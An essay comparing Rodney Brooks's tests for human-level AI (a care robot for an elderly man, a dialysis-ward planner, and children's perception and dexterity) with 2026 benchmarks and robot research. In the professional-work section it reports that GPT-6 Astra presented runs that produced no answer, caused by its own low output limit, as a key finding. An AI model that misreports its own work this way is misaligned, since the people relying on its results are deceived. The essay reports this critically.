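One morning ECW helps Rodney out of bed and notices that his pajamas are wet. Rodney realizes this and asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks asks when ECW should keep the secret and when it should reveal it for Rodney's own good, but he doesn't answer the question. He expects early robots to follow fixed rules that will sometimes seem inhuman. He wants a robot as intelligent as a person to make a nuanced decision and explain how it weighed the two sides.

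A good human carer would probably keep quiet about a single accident. If it kept happening, or began just after a change of medicine, the doctor might be able to treat the cause, and the carer would urge Rodney to tell the doctor himself before doing so without his knowledge. The children have a weaker claim to be told than the doctor, unless they have taken over his medical decisions. Reporting could also leave ECW noticing less, because Rodney may start hiding things or refusing its help if he finds out.

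All this assumes that Rodney is still fit to decide. Brooks says that as Rodney declines, ECW may have to change whom it mainly takes instructions from. But if ECW makes that judgment alone, it decides when it may stop obeying him. Rodney could read and agree to fixed rules while he was well, an advantage Brooks doesn't mention. ECW also has cloud accounts, so keeping quiet about Rodney's bed-wetting would do little to protect his privacy if the manufacturer's servers recorded every incident.

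An LLM can already give sensible answers about this case. To act well in it, a system would also need enough experience with Rodney, over years, to tell a bad night from the start of a decline.

### The services logistics planner

The second job, services logistics planner (SLP), doesn't require a body. SLP designs workplaces that have staff, machines and customers. In Brooks's example, a hospital asks it to fit a dialysis ward, where machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, into a fixed space. SLP produces a layout, lists of equipment, a staffing plan and an analysis of how people will behave there. The clients then question SLP and change their minds.

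The request leaves out much of what the ward needs. Nobody tells SLP that people in the waiting room will be bored, or that patients and relatives will be bored in different ways. Relatives want snacks, patients need suitable food before and after treatment, and everyone wants to know when the next turn will come. The corridors have to work for cleaners, emergency teams and new machines. Terrible traffic may make several patients late on the same day, and missing dialysis can kill them, so the ward needs a backup plan. SLP also has to push back when the hospital tries to save money on something essential.

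An insurance company will also want to know how many patients the ward can handle, what might hurt them apart from their illness, and how SLP established that the design meets the fire code. A plausible explanation made up afterward is worse than no answer, because the insurer would use it to price the risk.

Brooks adds that this must be the first dialysis ward ever designed, to rule out the answer of the "Deep Learning fan boy" who would train a network on thousands of existing wards. People have always had to handle tasks that nobody had done before.

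This argument was stronger against the AI of 2018 than it is now. An image-labelling network of that time needed many examples of the thing it was supposed to label. LLMs learn from general text, and even a world without dialysis would have plenty of text about hospitals, queues, plumbing and bored relatives. A human designer of the first ward would start from much the same knowledge. The test is also hard to run on today's models because they have been trained on text about real dialysis wards, so testers would have to find a new kind of facility.

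A reader made a different objection in a comment under the essay. People can design things that have never existed, but they often do it badly at first and improve the design later, so a planner that got everything right the first time would be a Super Intelligence. The reader has a point, because Brooks asks for an agent as good as a person but also says that it must get the details "incredibly correct." Brooks compares the task to assignments given to senior military officers, but they have staffs. A fairer standard would be a good human team's first attempt, including its revisions.

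### Who decides whether the machine is good enough

Brooks gives no pass mark for either job. He compares them to a PhD, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice test, and says we would have to keep challenging and evaluating the systems over many years. In Part IV, he rejects formal tests and competitions because he fears people would game them as they gamed the Turing test. He is content to let the market choose the best versions.

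Sales would be a poor measure of intelligence. They can show which care robot is most popular, but not whether any of them is as good as a person. Rodney's children or his insurer might buy the robot, and they could prefer a cheap one that tells them everything. Buyers would also discover some faults only after frail people had suffered from them.

Nils Nilsson, who helped develop the robot Shakey, had already proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test," which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Unlike Brooks's proposal, this test produces a number and gives credit for partial success. But engineers could raise the number by building a separate special-purpose machine for each job, so Nilsson argued for general systems that can learn any of them. Brooks chose a job that itself requires general ability, since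 ECW has to be a nurse, a cook and a tactful family friend.

### AI at professional work

Recent benchmarks are closer to Nilsson's idea than to Brooks's. Their tasks take hours or days, whereas a fair trial of SLP would have to follow a real building for years.

Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, tried models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the standard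 either.

One of the failures is particularly relevant to SLP. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A planner that made the same kind of mistake might leave a ward unstaffed in the evening and then conclude that few patients use it at that time.

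Other results vary widely with the tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of a set of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) introduced a benchmark in November with hard tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, on which the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, and think OpenAI's GDPval is wrong to select fields by their share of the economy. A reader of Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent completed 2.5% of 240 real freelance projects, but that result dates from the time of GPT-5 and is weak evidence about current models.

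In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which he notes leaves out most actual jobs. Most of the SLP job would fit that definition. The models can already talk with clients, read their documents and take into account that relatives may get bored. They can't yet be trusted to notice their own serious mistakes, which disqualifies them from work on a dialysis ward.

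### Reading and writing code

Programming is among the professions where AI has made its most impressive progress, though Brooks had described it in Part III as far beyond the AI of 2018. Besides his list-reversing routine, he used a short function from Apple's TextEdit program as an example. Looking only at that function, he worked out in a few minutes that it compares two text encodings, which are ways of storing characters as numbers, so that a sorting program can put them in order. He guaranteed that no AI program of the day could deduce as much.

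Brooks was probably right about 2018, but he misread part of the code. He concluded that encodings with one byte per character always come first. The code puts Unicode first, as described in the comment above it, and Unicode encodings aren't limited to one byte per character. His mistake shows that human understanding of code is fallible too, and that he didn't quite meet the standard he was setting.

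Brooks thought code would be hard for AI partly because so much of its meaning is in names and comments, which the computer ignores. Debugging programs of the time also mostly ignored them. But LLMs learned from code and ordinary English together, so a name like "reverse" helps them much as it helps a programmer. Brooks also cited Turing's proof that no program can answer certain questions about the behavior of every program. That limit doesn't stop human programmers, who get by with rough models and experiments, and AI agents can run the code and see what fails too.

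In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra, after extensive use, as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers." Opinions of its relative strength differ. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) places it behind Claude Fable 5.1 at programming, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Astra's successor "bad at software engineering." But all the systems being ranked write and debug real programs.

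Skill with code is still not enough for the rapid self-improvement that Brooks argued against. An LLM's abilities are mostly in its weights, which nobody can read line by line as he read TextEdit's code. Even a model that understood its source code perfectly would have to improve its successor by writing training programs and running experiments, which take computing power and time.

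## The abilities of young children as a measure of machines

Caring for Rodney and designing a dialysis ward are jobs for experienced adults. In Part IV, Brooks gives researchers four goals to work on first:

- recognizing objects as well as a two-year-old
- understanding speech as well as a four-year-old
- using hands as skillfully as a six-year-old
- understanding other people as well as an eight-year-old

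Part II doesn't propose these goals, and Part I uses a child only for the joke score of six hundred. Brooks expects ECW and SLP to need all four abilities. He says even a machine with them would have come only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence.

Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers might find it easier to build a "child machine" and educate it than to imitate an adult mind. Brooks and his students at MIT started building a humanoid robot called Cog in 1992 and hoped it would learn partly by interacting with people, as infants do. Both men saw childhood as a route to adult intelligence. The levels in Part IV are only targets, and a machine doesn't have to develop as a child does to reach them. Brooks recommends building in some of the important abilities, as evolution did, instead of making the machine learn everything.

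### Chairs, keys and giraffes

A two-year-old can tell that something is a chair even if it has the wrong number of legs, is made of a strange material or is doll-sized. She can also see that a rock would do as a seat. Brooks concludes that she connects what she sees with what it is for. He adds that she needs only one example. After seeing her first giraffe, whether as a drawing, a stuffed toy or a live animal glimpsed for a few seconds, she will recognize giraffes in every other form.

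Brooks once demonstrated this during a public talk, when a mother was about to leave with a noisy two-year-old. He called the girl up on stage and showed her one of his keys, which she had never seen before. "A key," she said, with a little scorn. The story is weak evidence, because she had seen other keys, and the image-labelling networks of 2018 could also label a new key after training on many others. The giraffe is a better example, since those networks typically needed hundreds of pictures of each thing. A tester would have to invent an animal to try it on today's models, because those models have been trained on many pictures of giraffes.

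Comparisons between children and vision models have mostly measured other abilities. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 388 visual puzzles that require very little language or knowledge. In one, three crossing lines connect pieces of trash to colored bins, and the task is to match each piece to its bin. Another type involves counting the blocks in a stack, including the hidden ones. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

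The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 or 12 from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A model that describes a tangled line as a series of turns can easily switch to the wrong line at a crossing.

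That was in January 2026. By July, Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.5% on the same benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, according to a table from the Chinese developer Moonshot that ProPakistani reproduced. These models could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel. The puzzles had also been public for half a year, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones.

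Brooks says that a machine needn't copy human methods, so he has little ground to object if a model follows a line by writing a program, which no child does. In Part IV he also asks enthusiasts for machine learning whether they would trust their taxes to a spreadsheet or to a network that had learned from millions of spreadsheets, and he expects them to choose the spreadsheet. A model with Python gets some of the benefit of each, because the trained network decides what to measure and an ordinary program measures it.

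*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on other simple visual tasks. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32, and GPT-5 averaged 67.33. GPT-5 is several generations old, so this gap has probably narrowed too.

None of these puzzles tests whether a machine can tell that a rock would make a good seat. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *π0.7*, where they told a robot to pick up the object they would use to eat soup. Their model followed instructions like this much better than its predecessors. But a spoon that looks like other spoons is easier to recognize than a chair with five legs.

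### Conversation among several people

Most four-year-olds can't read, but they can follow a conversation for many minutes, understand unfinished sentences, know when they are interrupting, and notice when someone they know sounds different from usual. When three or four people are talking, children this age can tell from gaze and tone of voice which remarks are meant for them, without hearing their name. Brooks adds that they know when they are lying and try not to let their voices reveal it.

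LLMs first learned a different part of language than children do. They handle hypotheticals, complicated tenses and nonsense, which are also on Brooks's list, but they learned mainly from text, which leaves out most of a speaker's gaze and tone. Suppose Rodney's family is at dinner and his daughter says, "He hasn't had his pills. Could you get them?" If she is looking at her brother, she is asking him, and ECW should stay where it is. A transcript of the dinner wouldn't show where she was looking.

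The same omission limits what we can learn from the available comparisons with children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The larger models did well on one task, matching a sentence to one of four pictures, but in that task nobody interrupts and it is always clear who is being addressed.

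In 2018 Brooks predicted that a conversational agent would keep track of long-term context without falling into recognizable patterns. He expected a laboratory version in 2023 at the earliest and a deployed one in 2025. After ChatGPT came out, he counted the part about avoiding recognizable patterns as fulfilled. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been "too optimistic" about long-term context. He thinks he may also have been too optimistic about many of his other 2018 forecasts for robots and AI.

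### Shoelaces and chopsticks

The six-year-old described in Part IV can tie her shoelaces, use chopsticks, write legibly, cut vegetables with a little instruction, and pick up a cat safely. Before she reaches for something new, she judges whether she needs one hand, two hands or her whole body, and she shapes her hand before it gets there. Brooks wrote in 2018 that no robot could do any of this in a new place with objects it had never encountered.

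Brooks has since added comparisons with children of other ages. In January 2026 he pointed out that children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house on their first visit, and that by four they can open doors with unfamiliar handles. He said a nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does on foot, if the packages were light enough, and that he had seen no laboratory demonstration remotely like that.

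The π0.7 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is one of the stronger attempts at general robot dexterity. It uses an instruction, pictures from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints to generate a short sequence of movements, usually about a second long. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, and then the model generates a new one from new pictures. A second model can help by generating a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

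Ai and colleagues trained the model on failures as well as successes. They labelled each recording with its speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When they run the robot, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. With these labels, the model kept improving as they added poor recordings, which could otherwise have made it worse.

They then tried it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. It followed most of them, including some for tidying up and cleaning spills. Across all their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. So Brooks's statement that no robot could do any of these things in a new place is out of date. But a carer that fails at least one time in five is no use to Rodney,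 and none of the experiments involved lifting a person.

The robot still needed a person to teach it longer tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through each step. The researchers used these spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot then did about as well without the person.

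Ai and colleagues tested the model on folding shirts with a pair of heavy robot arms for which they had no laundry data. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had never folded shirts with these arms either, controlled them remotely and succeeded 80.6% of the time.

The operators had a lifetime of experience with cloth, but when they had to work through two-fingered grippers, they did no better than the robot on their first attempts. This suggests that, with this equipment, the software was no longer the obvious weak point. It doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person, since the operators would have done far better with their own hands.

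### The missing sense of touch

That result partly supports an argument Brooks made in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He complains that companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to train robots on videos of people working, which contain no touch data, even though human dexterity depends on touch. In one experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

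Brooks expects enthusiasts to answer that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. He replies that in each case people had already found a good way to record the data. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed while working out what a listener needs to hear. Image networks had special layers modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, send and play back touch.

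The claim about image networks is the weakest part of this argument, because many newer networks don't use those layers. But they still learn from images, and learning can't recover information that a recording leaves out and that can't be inferred from the rest of it.

Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Their training usually teaches them to choose each action based on what their sensors detect at that moment. People seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

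Brooks quotes the company Figure's argument that skills can transfer directly from everyday video to a humanoid because it sees and moves much as a person does. The results for π0.7 are a better reply to Brooks, even though its robots aren't humanoids. The model has no touch sensors, yet it controls robots that peel carrots and make espresso. Ai and colleagues also found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth, so more varied data may help further.

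Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already explained why robots can do some of these tasks. When a robot folds a towel, its cameras can show whether it has a good grip, and an error of a centimeter or two doesn't matter. Peeling a carrot seems harder to explain this way, since it takes steady pressure. Holson proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

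The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. So I think a lack of touch will first make robots slow and unreliable, which is already a serious problem in a carer.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He now adds that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In January 2026 he said that the real progress had been in suction grippers, which pick objects out of jumbled piles much better than any robot hand with fingers. He suspects that specialized grippers will predominate. They might be profitable, but they would move away from the goal of matching a six-year-old's hands, which are useful because they can do many different things.

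### The toy elephant

An eight-year-old knows that other people can believe things that aren't true. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task, which goes like this in Brooks's version:

1. A child watches a woman see that Box A contains a toy elephant and Box B is empty.
2. The woman leaves the room.
3. The experimenter moves the elephant to Box B while the child watches.
4. The experimenter asks where the elephant is, and the child says Box B.
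5. The experimenter asks where the woman will look for it when she comes back.

The right answer is Box A. To get it, the child has to keep what she knows separate from what the woman believes. Very young children tend to say Box B. Most children can answer correctly well before they are eight, but the eight-year-old Brooks describes can also infer what people want from their actions, and point a stranger in the right direction without being asked.

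An LLM's training data may contain this story many times, so a correct answer proves little. A better test changes a detail. If the boxes are made of glass, the woman will see the elephant in Box B as soon as she returns, but a model that has only memorized the usual answer will still give Box A.

The comparison by Tan and colleagues includes illustrated stories about people's beliefs and emotions. The larger models answered most like the more able children, while the smallest models made mistakes like those of the less able children, who were often younger. But every model, including GPT-5.3, was close to chance at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. Newer models may well do better, and the researchers allowed only short answers, which limits how much a model can reason. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to give a model a mental age, because abilities that develop together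 in children can be very far apart in a machine.

The stories also make the task easier by including the question. Suppose Rodney's daughter moves his glasses while he is asleep. ECW should realize, without being asked, that he will look for them where he left them. To do that, it has to keep track all day of who saw what.

Brooks listed the four levels as ways to make "immediate progress," but his dated predictions put this kind of understanding very far off. He expects a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does to arrive even later than the doglike one. In his wording, the doglike robot only has to *seem* intelligent, attentive and faithful, while the other needs a "real idea" of human existence. People could still argue about whether that idea was real even after the robot had behaved perfectly for years.

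### Judging by acquaintance

As with the two jobs, Brooks doesn't want anyone to turn the four levels into tests. He wants well-informed people with long experience of children to spend a lot of time with the machine and then judge it. He compares this to recognizing art or pornography, which people do without a formal definition. He worries that people would game a test, and he also objects that tests measure performance when he cares about competence, and that competitions encourage groupthink.

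The sudden improvement on the BabyVision puzzles shows why he worries. It may reflect much better vision, clever use of Python, practice on similar puzzles, or all of these, and the score alone doesn't show which. Someone who used the model every day for months would have a better idea of whether it could find a dropped pill on a patterned carpet.

But Brooks also calls the levels "unambiguous," which they can't be if they have no definition and depend on each judge's impressions. Two careful judges could disagree about whether a robot had reached the level of a six-year-old, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Judges might also raise their standards as they got used to the machines. And developers now replace their models every few months, so a model could be obsolete before anyone knew it well.

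Brooks's objection to competitions is also hard to reconcile with his own account of their history. Earlier in Part IV, he says that a driving competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, "lead directly" to all the current work on self-driving cars. The competition could do this because everyone could see whether a car had finished the course.

The two methods can be combined. Testers could put a robot in twenty unfamiliar homes for a month, count what it breaks and how often someone has to help, and then ask the families what it was like. Using different homes every year would make the test hard to game. Researchers could compare the numbers from year to year, and the test would keep most of what Brooks values in long acquaintance.

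### Whether the child has to come first

Brooks calls the four abilities "crucial" for AGI. If he meant that machines would need them to do advanced intellectual work, he was wrong. AI systems prove major theorems while robots still have trouble with laundry. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. Perception and movement feel easier to us than mathematics because they evolved over a very long time, while mathematics is new.

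People don't need manual dexterity to be intelligent either. Someone who has never been able to use their hands can run a company or prove theorems. SLP has no body, so it doesn't need to tie shoelaces, although Brooks says that both jobs will draw on all four abilities. It does need to know what nurses can reach and carry, but it can learn a lot of that from text. It has a stronger need for social understanding, because a planner that can't work out what patients will misunderstand would design a bad ward.

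If AGI means the general competence of a human being, however, a system that can't make a bed lacks part of it, even if it is good at mathematics. Machines' success at proving theorems doesn't change that, but it does show that the abilities are more separate than Brooks assumed, and that the age at which children learn something is a poor guide to when machines will.

His 2025 essay suggests that a better guide is whether people have recorded the skill in a form that machines can learn from. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof. But there are very few recordings of touch, and a robot that practices on frail people can hurt them. This explanation can also be tested. Brooks describes an MIT device that lets a person work through a robot hand with touch sensors, so that researchers can record what the sensors detect along with how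 the person moves the hand. He will have been right about touch if robots trained on such recordings soon learn to button shirts while those trained on video stay clumsy. If video and more varied practice are enough, he will have made the same mistake about manual skill that he made about code.
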